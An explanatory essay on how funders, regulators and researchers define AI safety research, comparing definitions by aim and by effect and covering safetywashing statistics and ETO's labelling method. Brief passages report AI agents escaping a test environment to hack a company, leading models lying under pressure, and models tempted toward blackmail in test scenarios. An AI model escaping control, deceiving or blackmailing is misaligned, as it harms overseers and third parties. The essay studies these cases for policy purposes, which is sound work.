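# Defining AI safety research: how expert bodies decide what counts and set ethical rules for it

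## What safety research is and who writes rules for it

AI safety research is research meant to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. Such harm can come from a hiring model that marks down women, a chatbot that helps someone make a weapon, or an AI agent (a system that plans and acts with little or no human oversight) that escapes its operators' control. Much current work concerns general-purpose AI, which can perform, or which developers can adapt to perform, a wide range of tasks. The language models behind chatbots are a familiar example.

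AI safety research is a young field. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) traces its early technical agenda to a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. Governments became involved later. In 2023, the United Kingdom held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and founded an AI Safety Institute. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for the UK Parliament, describes the institute as the world's first state-sponsored organisation of its kind. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

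Attempts to distinguish AI safety research from neighbouring fields rely on a few recurring terms. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply, for example by designing a network that learns as much from half the data. A safety project might remove weapons-related text from the data before training. An evaluation tests what an AI system can do or tends to do, such as by asking a model how to synthesise a dangerous chemical and recording whether it answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a score, which lets people compare models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) gives the example of a benchmark built from software tasks that take human professionals seconds, minutes or hours. A rising score on it can be a warning to a safety team and good news to a product team.

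Dual-use research produces results that can be used both to protect and to harm. For example, a collection of prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards shows the developer what to fix, but anyone else who sees the prompts can use them until the fix is made.

### Four invented proposals

Definitions are hard to judge in the abstract, so it helps to have cases. The four research proposals below are invented.

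In Proposal A, a university group wants to develop a method for reading a language model's internal workings. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, explains that looking inside a model is easy, but all one sees is rows of numbers. The group would match patterns in those numbers to ideas a person can recognise, then alter a pattern and see whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Researchers call this interpretability. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that such knowledge makes a model's behaviour easier to predict and steer. A developer could presumably also use it to build a stronger model.

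In Proposal B, a company wants to train its chatbot to follow instructions better. Paid raters would compare pairs of answers, and the company would train the model to produce answers like the ones they prefer. CSET counts reward learning, which is closely related to this work, as safety research because it narrows the gap between what people intend and what a system does. The proposed training would also produce a chatbot that more people will pay for.

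In Proposal C, a non-profit organisation wants to audit a hiring model for bias by feeding it pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name and comparing the scores. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Terms and definitions* defines an audit as measuring a system against existing requirements, which here would come from discrimination law. The hiring model does only one job, and employers were causing this kind of harm long before AI.

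In Proposal D, a security laboratory wants to test whether a general-purpose model can break into computers. It would build a practice network with known flaws, give the model a target and some tools, and record how far it gets. Casper and Mindermann list harder tests of this sort among the current research priorities. But to learn anything from the test, the laboratory has to get the model to produce the best attack it can.

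### Two questions in one phrase

"Safe AI research" can mean research that makes AI safer, or research that people can carry out safely and ethically. The first sense concerns whether a project belongs to the field, while the second concerns how it is conducted, including who could get hurt, who agreed to take part, and what might leave the laboratory.

Proposal D shows how much the answers can differ. Most people would classify it as safety research, but it could still go badly wrong if the practice network turned out to be connected to the internet. Something similar happened in the summer of 2026. Rough recounts that AI agents running on an OpenAI model escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and hacked into Hugging Face, a machine-learning company. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* ranks it as the most severe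 activity of this kind the company has identified from its models.

Proposal B can get the opposite result. A strict reviewer might call it product development and refuse it a safety grant, yet find nothing wrong with how the company plans to run it. Ethical rules can still apply to a project that doesn't count as safety research. NeurIPS's *Code of Ethics*, which applies to papers at one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires researchers who use crowdsourced workers to pay at least the minimum hourly rate in the region where the work takes place, whatever the project's topic.

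Some ethical problems are specific to safety work and come from doing it well. In red-teaming, for example, testers play the part of ill-intentioned users and try to draw harmful output from a model. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reports that its analysis required reading accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm, and advises other researchers to plan for the same exposure. Even a careful definition of safety research would not have alerted the researchers to this problem. Ethics reviewers should therefore be no more lenient with a project because it is labelled safety research, and passing ethics review is not evidence that a project makes AI safer.

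### What hangs on the label

The boundaries of a discipline affect who gets funding. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that they also determine whom the public regards as an expert and whose concerns reach political discussion. If bias doesn't count as AI safety, the non-profit behind Proposal C loses a grant and may also lose its invitation to the meeting where officials decide what to regulate.

Counts of the field's size also depend on what is labelled safety research, though less visibly. ETO, a project that publishes data on research trends, had staff at CSET mark articles as safety research or not, using a definition the two had developed together. It then trained a classifier to imitate those judgements and ran it on the English-language AI articles in its database. The definition is deliberately broad. It includes work on bias but excludes most research on privacy-preserving machine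 learning, and public policy papers are unlikely to qualify. A different definition would give a different count from the same articles, which is why ETO asks readers to treat its figures as estimates.

*On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* covers only models that the researchers had a licence or institutional authorisation to attack, and they accepted that this narrowed the study. A developer that grants such permission only to safety researchers needs a way to identify them. So does a legislature that writes a research exemption, a clause that frees research from duties the law would otherwise impose. If the exemption covers only safety research, every company has a reason to describe its projects as safety research.

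Competing AI developers also want to know what they may discuss with each other. Casper and Mindermann compare AI developers with Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but collaborate on aviation safety information and standards. They see room for similar cooperation on risk evaluations, risk-management standards and ways to verify that companies keep their commitments. Competition law makes rivals cautious about any joint arrangement, so it matters whether a topic counts as safety or product strategy.

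Most recently, the distinction between safety and capabilities research has come up in proposals to limit how AI companies use computing power, or compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log their compute use, sort it into capabilities and non-capabilities work, and publish the totals. In their illustration, capabilities research uses 66% of a company's compute without a limit and 20% with one. They count work as capabilities research if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even when it also improves safety. Proposal A could easily count as capabilities research under that definition. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a classification that still works when companies reframe their activities to avoid it. They would rather classify some harmless projects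 as capabilities work than miss a real advance.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to care about borderline projects. In Gan's economic model, fixing safety's share of compute before anyone knows which safety methods will work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capability. Proposals A and B might both advance capability.

### Who issues what, and with what force

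Several kinds of bodies define AI safety research and set rules for it. Their documents can look very similar, but in practice they differ in who has to follow them.

| Body | What it typically issues | Who must follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | A report or expert consultation | Nobody |
| Standards organisation | A technical standard or vocabulary | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires it |
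| Funder | A call for proposals and grant conditions | Applicants and grant-holders |
| University ethics committee | A decision on one study | Researchers at that institution |
| Conference or professional society | A code of ethics | Authors who submit papers; members |
| Regulator | A code of practice showing how to comply with a law | Companies that sign it; the law itself binds the others too |
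| Legislature | A statute, with any exemptions | Everyone the statute covers |

Advisory bodies often explicitly disclaim authority. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes no specific policy recommendations. Its advisory panel, which included nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, gave only technical feedback, and the writers kept full discretion over the content. In the United States, the National Academies issue consensus studies on topics as broad as AI and the future of work. They also produce quicker pieces, such as the "rapid expert consultation" on AI and cybersecurity that Kearney (2026) mentions in *How the National Academies Are Informing Discussions of AI Progress and Safety*. Such documents can still be influential, because people drafting rules under a deadline tend to borrow wording that many experts have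 already debated.

A document called a "standard" may not be binding. Two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, jointly publish a vocabulary of AI terms, ISO/IEC (2022), for companies, government agencies and non-profits, but none of them has to use it. The Australian government also issued a Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which the responsible department replaced with simpler guidance in October 2025.

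A university ethics committee has a much narrower remit but real power within it. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that since the 1960s such committees have reviewed studies before they begin. They can reject a proposal unless the researchers change its design. Professional societies have less power, but the *Code of Professional Ethics and Conduct* of AAAI, a society of AI researchers, also serves as a basis for remediation when someone violates it.

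Even a statute, the strongest kind of rule, may not bind anyone for years if it only lets the government make regulations later. The UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 lets the government make regulations on AI safety, particularly on harms from illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that the government had not used this power as of mid-October 2026.

### Scattered guidance

Someone who wanted to run Proposal D properly would not find one document that covers it. As of December 2026, there appears to be no ethics code written specifically for AI safety research that organizations other than its issuer accept. This claim covers only codes that are public and easy to find, and a company or funder may well have an unpublished one.

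The existing rules are either general or written for related activities. The NeurIPS and AAAI codes cover machine learning and the AI profession as a whole, and ICML, another large conference, refers its authors to the NeurIPS code for detail. The European Commission's *Living guidelines on the responsible use of generative AI in research* (2026), now in a fourth version, are for scientists who use AI as a tool. One forum post, *What would an IRB-like policy for AI experiments look like?*, sketches a review process for experiments on AI systems that might matter morally or strategically. Its author does not think approval has to be mandatory, and doubts that the idea will ever get the push that research scandals gave to the review of human studies. University committees developed to protect human participants. Proposal D has none, so a committee might approve it with little scrutiny.

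AI safety research also lacks an agreed definition, although some related terms have been defined. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, has published definitions of AI incidents and related terms, with help from the Digital Safety Research Institute. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) covers AI used inside safety equipment and safety equipment used around AI. ETO found "no widely accepted standards for what's in and out" of the field and wrote its own definition. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *An end-to-end view of AI safety* also reports that there is no shared definition, and Rough was still calling AI safety "an emerging concept" in October 2026. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that the meaning of "safety" in AI has expanded to include both milder harms and new kinds of harm.

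The Singapore Consensus, which drew on more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, is probably the best source for a common definition, although its glossary has no entry for AI safety or safety research. The glossary does define alignment, control, assurance and intelligence, but a note limits those definitions to that document. The closest the document comes to defining safety research is a sentence that limits its scope to technical research that makes AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". Proposal B would make AI somewhat more trustworthy and somewhat more powerful, and the word "merely" leaves unclear how much of each is allowed.

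## Choosing between a definition by aim and a definition by effect

Suppose a funder has to decide whether Proposal B, the plan to train a chatbot to follow instructions better, counts as safety research. Under a definition by aim, the decision depends on the company's purpose. Under a definition by effect, it depends on what the work will probably change, and the work usually has to improve safety more than it improves capability.

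### The Safety Conception

The philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a definition by aim, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms" from the development and deployment of AI systems. A project with that aim qualifies whatever its methods or the size of the harm, even if it fails completely.

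This definition is broad, but it leaves out much work on AI and ethics. Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude, for example, research on whether a government has the right to let an algorithm make certain decisions, which is a question about legitimacy even if the algorithm harms nobody. They also exclude research on how AI could enable new forms of political representation.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini think many safety researchers would probably accept the Safety Conception if asked, but doubt that researchers consistently apply it. They draw on the philosopher Sally Haslanger's distinction between a group's manifest concept, which its members believe they are using, and its operative concept, which determines how they sort actual cases. A funder's website may show its manifest concept, for example, but its list of grants is a better guide to its operative one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's own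 evidence comes from published descriptions of the field, which often start with harm in general and then turn to catastrophe. A 2021 paper by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, defines safety research as making machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Such wording shows a tendency to focus on catastrophe, but not how often anyone turned a project away because of it.

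Two more recent papers use different definitions of AI safety. *Whose Safety?* (2026), which uses language models to classify research, treats the choice of definition as its main design decision. It adopts a narrow one, covering misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, because that definition now dominates the safety frameworks of leading AI developers and determines which risks trigger action under them. But *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) selects the 210 benchmarks it reviews using a definition almost identical to the Safety Conception, and they include tests for bias. The definition used seems to depend on who is applying it and for what purpose.

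Harding and Kirk-Giannini base their argument for the broad reading on the premise that a concept of AI safety should both explain why the recognised topics belong to one field and help to reduce harm.

On explanation, they point out that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models, using methods that have no special connection to catastrophe. A language model produces both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in its training text, so a definition that covers only the instructions splits a single research problem. They similarly object to treating AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, because that would leave out theoretical work on whether intelligent agents tend to seek power.

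One argument about reducing harm compares two imagined research communities. The first prioritises projects by how much harm of any kind it expects them to prevent. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, so it starts by discarding options that might have prevented more harm. It also rewards researchers for how they describe their work, since two groups could run much the same experiments and only the group that mentioned future systems would qualify.

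Harding and Kirk-Giannini address the worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They argue that work on catastrophic risk would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

That reply holds only if the community ranks projects by expected harm reduction. The Safety Conception doesn't rank projects, so it treats a hopeless project with a good aim the same as a promising one. The case for this definition by aim therefore relies on a separate judgement about effects, which a funder would still have to make.

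### A narrower aim

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published the *AI Existential Safety Research Definition*. It covers research on the most probable ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe, one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, as extinction would. It also covers technical research that could, if successful, help reduce that risk to extremely low levels.

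The words "could, if successful" make this definition depend partly on possible results, not only on aim. Interpretability work, for example, counts to the extent that it helps people analyse whether a system's future behaviour could be catastrophic, regardless of why researchers do it.

The document also lists work that does not automatically count, such as keeping autonomous vehicles from colliding, stopping systems that predict reoffending from discriminating by race, and making AI systems more competent in general. Any of this work can still qualify if it is part of a "coherent plan" to generalise it and use it to minimise existential risk.

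*“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, a blog post by a founding research director of the UK's institute, explains the history of the word "existential" in the title. According to the post, people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015, hoping to make their concern respectable by grouping it with problems like car crashes. When the term became too diluted for some of them, they popularised "AI existential safety". This is one insider's recollection, but it suggests that a funder with a narrow remit could easily put "existential" in the title and leave "safety" for everyone to use.

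### Hard cases for definitions by aim

In a forum debate about how to define alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), one participant proposed classifying work by the researcher's primary goal. Work aimed mainly at making AI aligned would be alignment research, and work aimed mainly at making it more capable would be capabilities research. Another participant replied with two awkward cases.

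Suppose a company trains a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, to study how to make such models safe. Under the Safety Conception, the training run counts as safety research if that really is its purpose, even though it produces the same model that a company interested only in capability would have produced. The Future of Life Institute's definition handles this case a little better, because improving general competence doesn't automatically count as safety research and the company would have to present its plan. A reviewer could then ask whether an existing model would work just as well for the study.

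Suppose a researcher studies how neural networks work purely out of curiosity. Judged by motive, this is basic science, and the participant who proposed the goal-based definition accepted this. The objector found it strange that someone could read all of a scientist's papers and still not know whether they were alignment research. The Safety Conception can make this less of a problem because it concerns the project's aim, which need not be the researcher's personal motive. The Future of Life Institute's definition avoids the problem because it depends on what the findings could be used for.

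Stated aims are also easy to fake. If grants go to people with the right motives, applicants will learn to profess them, and a funder may end up selecting for membership of a community. One participant in the debate defended the use of motives on the grounds that people usually do say what theirs are, and that researchers know their own motives far better than the long-term impact of their work. This is sensible advice for a researcher choosing a project but a weak rule for grants, and the same participant agreed that grantmakers should judge whether the proposed research looks useful.

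A funder can still define safety research by its aim if it requires the research plan to reflect that aim. The applicant would name the harm and the systems that cause it, and explain how a result would reduce the harm. The funder could also ask what the team would do differently if it only wanted a more capable model. If the team would change nothing, the stated aim isn't affecting the research.

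Another suggestion from the debate is that reviewers check whether the work concerns a model's worst behaviour or its average performance, and whether it tries to understand the model's internal workings or only its outputs. Both features are visible in a proposal, so the test doesn't rely on motives or results. Proposal A, the interpretability project, does well on it and Proposal B does poorly. But the suggestion came from people worried about misaligned AI, and it would be an odd way to assess an audit of a hiring model.

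### Safety compared with capability

The idea of defining safety research by its effect on the balance between safety and capability goes back to *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). They observe that a more intelligent system may avoid more accidents but may also do more damage if misused. If a project raises both a safety score and general capability, the safety score alone doesn't show whether overall risk went down. They call the unintended gain in capability a "capabilities externality".

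They recommend that researchers measure changes in both the safety property they are working on and something that tracks general capability, such as accuracy on a standard image-recognition test. A project improves the balance between safety and capability if safety gains more than it would have by default.

Safety and capability have no common unit, so it isn't obvious what improving one "more than" the other means. Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate it with anomaly detection, which is recognising inputs unlike those a model was trained on. They plot how accurately image models classify pictures against how well they detect anomalies. More accurate models tend to detect anomalies better even when no one has worked on anomaly detection, so ordinary models form a rising line. A method makes differential progress when it moves a model above that line, meaning that the model detects anomalies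 better than its accuracy would predict.

Suppose ordinary models gain two points on a safety test for every point of capability, and a project produces a model with three more points of capability and ten more points of safety. Six of the ten safety points would have come with the capability gain, so the project itself contributed four. If safety had risen by only six points, the project would have been capabilities research, even if it was presented as safety research.

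Adversarial training clearly passes this test. It trains a model on inputs designed to fool it. This makes the model harder to fool, but also less accurate on ordinary images and more expensive to train. Training on users' preferences passes less clearly. Hendrycks and Mazeika point out that users prefer smarter models, so a model trained on their preferences about summaries and code may simply become more capable.

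They also respond to researchers who say that safety work requires advancing capabilities first. They argue that many safety problems can already be studied, and that the rest of the field will eventually develop the capabilities anyway. Under their definition, a company that trains a frontier model in order to study it would therefore not be doing safety research. Their answer is less convincing for problems that appear only in the newest models, whose internals outsiders may not be able to examine.

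### Measuring safetywashing

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues, including Hendrycks and Mazeika, turned the idea into a statistical method. Safetywashing means presenting work as safety research when it doesn't improve safety any more than it improves other properties of the system. They examined benchmarks rather than individual projects, testing whether models score higher on a given safety benchmark simply because the models are more capable.

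The team collected results for 27 base models, which have learned only to predict text, and 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each benchmark to an average of zero and a variance of one, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. Each model's value on that combination was its capability score. For example, a large Mixtral model scored 4.85 and a tiny Qwen model scored −7.56. Among chat models, this score accounted for 70.8% of the variation across all twelve benchmarks.

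Finally, the team ranked the chat models by capability and by each safety benchmark, with higher scores always meaning safer, and calculated how closely the rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% means that the order is identical, and −100% means that it is exactly reversed. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | The model recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
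| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Its decisions vary little with age, gender or race | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | It resists prompts meant to get past its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

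For comparison, mathematics scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests, correlate at 81.5%. The capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. Ren and colleagues treated correlations below 40% as low, but that threshold is a judgement. By their count, around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with capability.

The team cautioned that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test that gave out random scores would also have a correlation near zero. A rank correlation also doesn't show how much scores differ between models. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour, scores hardly differed from model to model, so nobody could advertise much progress on it, whatever the correlation was.

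Sometimes a different score solves the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, it is right 70% of the time when it reports 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, is the average squared gap between a model's probabilities and the actual outcomes. If c is the confidence a model reports and p is how often it is right at that confidence, the Brier score is the average of (p − c)² plus the average of p(1 − p). Only the first part measures calibration. The second is small whenever a model is nearly always right. Across chat models on one large knowledge test, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the square root of the first part alone had a correlation of 20.1%.

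### Working a correlation by hand

The method is simple enough to do on paper. An evaluator ranks five models from 1, the least capable, to 5, the most capable, and then ranks them on two safety tests, X and Y, with 5 as the safest. For each test, the evaluator subtracts each model's safety rank from its capability rank and squares the difference.

| Capability rank | Safety rank on X | Squared difference | Safety rank on Y | Squared difference |
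|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | | 14 |

For n models without ties, Spearman's rank correlation is 1 − 6 × (total of squared differences) ÷ (n × (n² − 1)). With five models the divisor is 5 × 24 = 120. Test X gives 1 − 12/120 = 0.9, and test Y gives 1 − 84/120 = 0.3.

The result for X suggests that a developer could raise its safety score just by building a more capable model, so a higher score on X is poor evidence of safety work. The result for Y is below the 0.4 line, which suggests that something besides capability affects the score, possibly safety training or noise.

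Five models are far too few to tell whether safety is related to capability. They can appear in 120 different orders, all equally likely if the two are unrelated. Five of those orders (about 4%) give a correlation of 0.9 or more, and 41 (about a third) give 0.3 or more. A reviewer should therefore take the result for X as a reasonable hint of a relationship and the result for Y as almost no evidence of one.

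### Newer evidence

Small samples have misled researchers. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. With seven models, they seemed to find a trade-off in which models that were better at recognising harmless activity were worse at staying out of harmful tasks (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven models at random from the 18, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

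The scoring rule also mattered. In R-Judge, one of the four benchmarks, a model reads records of what agents did and labels them safe or unsafe. The benchmark's headline score correlated at +0.76 with a test of general knowledge, while the share of harmless records that a model labelled correctly correlated at only +0.16 with the same test. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would also have beaten five of the 21 models on the headline score. AgentHarm, another of the benchmarks, counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a model can do well on it by being incompetent.

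Wang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between capability and safe behaviour. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak secrets, more capable models behaved worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. When the team expanded the group to 40 models, the correlation was −0.16, though they could not establish from the data that the relationship had really changed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes preliminary signs from several other benchmarks that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more on their own.

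*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the 2024 study's own summary, expects the results to change. It notes that TruthfulQA seemed less tied to capability among weaker models, and it predicts a similar shift for sycophancy. All the models tested are now several generations old, so a funder who copied the 2024 table into a grant policy would be relying on outdated results.

The approach has worked better as a guide to designing tests. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separated accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct, from honesty, which is whether it says what it believes. Most leading models often lied under pressure. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, so "truthfulness" covers two separate research topics.

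A definition by effect also needs a sound measure of safety, and many benchmarks don't provide one. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the benchmarks in their review mainly report pass-or-fail rates, and that only 36 of the 210 distinguish between degrees of harm. They note that halving a toxicity score doesn't necessarily halve the harm, so a project could greatly improve the measured balance without reducing harm much.

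### Applying the effect test to a single project

A benchmark's correlation with capability across models can't show what any one project causes. Developers with large budgets may also do more safety training, which would make safety and capability rise together even if neither caused the other. But safety training probably doesn't explain most of the pattern, because the 2024 data show somewhat lower but still substantial correlations among base models, which have had little or no safety training. These were 64.2% for MT-Bench and 69.7% for TruthfulQA.

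For a single project, the better test is to apply the new method to one model and measure safety and capability before and after. Even the Brier score can work for this, since calibration can improve while accuracy may stay about the same. Ren and colleagues accept this reasoning but doubt that researchers will keep controlling for capability. They report that early research on how models cope with corrupted images used measures that did so, but later work gradually stopped using them. Once a safety score becomes popular, developers are under pressure to raise it by the easiest means. It therefore makes sense to check a benchmark's correlation with capability before adopting it, and then to judge the work by a before-and-after comparison.

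When a panel decides on a grant, it has no measurements of the project's effects. Important discoveries tend to spread well beyond their original subject, and specialists disagree about which effects are good. In *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, Kirk-Giannini is sceptical of Inchul Yum's argument that progress on alignment probably makes the world less safe because it makes AI easier for malicious people to control. Still, if it is debatable whether a whole field makes the world more or less safe, a panel can't be very confident about one project.

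A panel can use a forecast, and Hendrycks and Mazeika supply a questionnaire that researchers could complete before starting. Researchers explain how the work improves safety more than capability, how it might speed up capabilities anyway, and whether it would help with general goals such as reasoning, planning, helpfulness or carrying out clear instructions. No single answer is decisive, and applicants have good reason to be optimistic about their own work. Ren and colleagues list grant applications among the sources of safetywashing, alongside public relations and the habit of treating whatever safety teams publish as safety research. A funder could therefore ask for the forecast at the start and release later payments only after seeing both measurements.

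A definition by effect may also seem to penalize useful work that happens to raise capability. How much it does depends on how strict the definition is. Under Dean and Larsen's compute-limit proposal, work is capabilities research if it raises capability at all. Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic test allows a gain in capability as long as the balance improves, and they suggest near-zero gains only for researchers who want to be more cautious.

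Ren and colleagues add that safety researchers should leave alone the problems that more capable models will solve anyway. This makes sense for a fund that invests in research for the next decade, but less sense for a regulator worried about a chatbot that millions of people are using this year. Solving the problems this way could also take a long time, and a correlation doesn't show how long.

### Verdicts on the four proposals

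The effect column uses Hendrycks and Mazeika's basic test, under which a gain in capability is acceptable if safety improves more than it would have by default.

| Proposal | Safety Conception | Future of Life Institute | Effect on the balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: reading a model's internal workings | Yes, if the project is meant to prevent harm | Yes, so far as it helps predict catastrophic behaviour | Unknown |
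| B: training a chatbot to follow instructions | Not as described | No, without a coherent plan | Probably not |
| C: auditing a hiring model for bias | Yes | No, without a coherent plan | Probably, if someone acts on the findings |
| D: testing whether a model can break into computers | Yes | Probably | Depends on who uses the results |

The definitions disagree most about Proposal C, the bias audit of a hiring model. The definition by aim excludes the audit unless it belongs to a larger plan, because it is nearly the same case as the Future of Life Institute's example of racial bias in predictions of reoffending. The audit does well under the definition by effect, since making a hiring model fairer is unlikely to make anyone's AI more powerful. The three main bias benchmarks in the 2024 study also had low correlations with capability, between −37.3% and 33.2%, though they tested chat models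 and so are only indirect evidence about a hiring model. The Safety Conception includes the audit as long as discrimination counts as harm. Fearnley and Habli describe traditional safety science as concerned with harm to health, property and the environment.

Measurement helps least with Proposal A. Ren and colleagues left out research on making models transparent because it had no well-established benchmarks. The university group could name the dangerous behaviour it hopes to detect, which would satisfy both definitions by aim. It could later report whether anyone had used the method to build a stronger model.

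In Proposal D, the laboratory's test doesn't change the model, so a before-and-after comparison would show no difference. The test's effect comes from what people do with the result. A developer might delay a release, or might train its next model on the practice network until that model breaks in more reliably. The 2024 study excluded such diagnostic tests from its analysis, which covered benchmarks on which researchers try to raise scores. An effect-based definition therefore needs a separate rule for evaluations, and reviewers could sensibly judge the laboratory's plan for controlling access to the practice network.

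Proposal B fails on all three counts as the company describes it, but it could pass the Safety Conception if the company sincerely aimed to prevent harm from misunderstood instructions. The evidence suggests it would have more trouble with a definition by effect. MT-Bench, which rewards the kind of answers people prefer, had a 78.7% correlation with capability, and Hendrycks and Mazeika list carrying out clear instructions as a general capability. A funder considering a safety grant could ask the company to name a specific harm and show that the training reduces it compared with an equally capable model that lacks the training.

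## Writing the list of what is in and out, and checking that reviewers agree

Whether a funder defines safety research by aim or by effect, the definition is only a sentence or two, and careful reviewers can still interpret it differently. Organisations that have to classify a lot of work therefore often add a list of topics that count and topics that don't. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) has published an unusually full account of how it wrote and tested such a list, although it wanted to count papers rather than award grants.

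### What counts

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on ensuring that AI systems in real-world use "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects". The definition specifies real-world use because laboratory results can be a poor guide to how a system will behave there, where the data may differ and some people may feed it malicious inputs. It defines research more by aim than by effect, but labellers infer the aim from a paper's main subject, so they don't have to guess at anyone's motives.

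Notes then explain the main phrases. "Focused on" means that a short impact assessment in a paper about something else isn't enough. The link to safe deployment also has to be direct. In ETO's example, a paper arguing that AI developers should favour utilitarian ethics over duty-based ethics probably doesn't count, while a paper on methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values probably does. Other drafters should use paired examples like this, because they show reviewers where to draw the line between papers with nearly the same vocabulary.

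"Intended function" is harder to determine, since developers rarely write down everything they don't want. Unless they have evidence otherwise, ETO's labellers assume that nobody intends an outcome that a reasonable outsider would condemn, so they can treat illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system as an adverse side effect. Side effects must come directly from what a deployed system does, so a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some types of government would not count.

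AI safety research normally includes work on robustness, explainability, alignment, unwanted bias, monitoring and control, and testing in the setting where people will use the system. It also includes reward specification, which means getting a system to pursue goals that are hard to write down, and some less obvious topics, such as training for users and developers.

### What doesn't count

ETO counts work on the responsible production of inputs, such as annotated data, only if it directly affects a deployed system's performance or side effects. It excludes most privacy-preserving machine learning under this rule. This is a narrow view of privacy, since a chatbot that repeats someone's medical records surely has an adverse side effect. The word "most" leaves room for a paper on that problem, but a hurried labeller could miss the exception.

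Research agendas are also out. Read literally, this rule excludes the 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that set out the field's early technical agenda. The rule may suit a count of research findings, but it would be a strange way to decide who is an expert in the field.

ETO's definition also excludes studies of the field itself, such as polls of researchers and statistical analyses of publications, so ETO's own figures don't count. Literature reviews do count, but a paper that both reviews the literature and analyses publication statistics could be included or excluded.

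Policy research is "less likely" to qualify, because it usually tries to change AI developers' incentives and doesn't address how to build AI safely. However, the list of included topics mentions AI governance measures that may affect a system's performance or side effects. Two reviewers could therefore disagree about whether a paper on compulsory incident reporting qualifies, and each could cite a line in support.

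ETO also excludes papers about using AI against problems that exist without it, such as crime or computer intrusions. Labellers leave out any paper whose subject or relevance to AI is unclear.

### From a draft to a count

ETO's *Documentation* and its account of the definition describe the procedure in enough detail for another organisation to follow:

1. ETO drafted the definition with specialists at CSET.
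2. CSET staff used the draft to label papers, and the team revised it over several rounds.
3. ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as relevant to AI safety or not. Other CSET researchers independently labelled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75% of the time.
4. The team added 15,000 unlabelled AI papers and divided the whole collection into 15% for developing rules, 15% for checking the result and 70% for training.
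5. It wrote 83 labelling rules. Of these, 69 looked for words, patterns or dates in a paper's title, abstract, venue or year of publication, and 14 used groups of papers with similar wording.
6. Software combined the output of the rules into a provisional label for each training paper, and the team trained a classifier on those labels.
7. ETO ran the classifier on all the English-language AI papers in its database.

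Each rule in the fifth step had to reach a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the labels it produced were correct. This figure is not the accuracy of the classifier as a whole.

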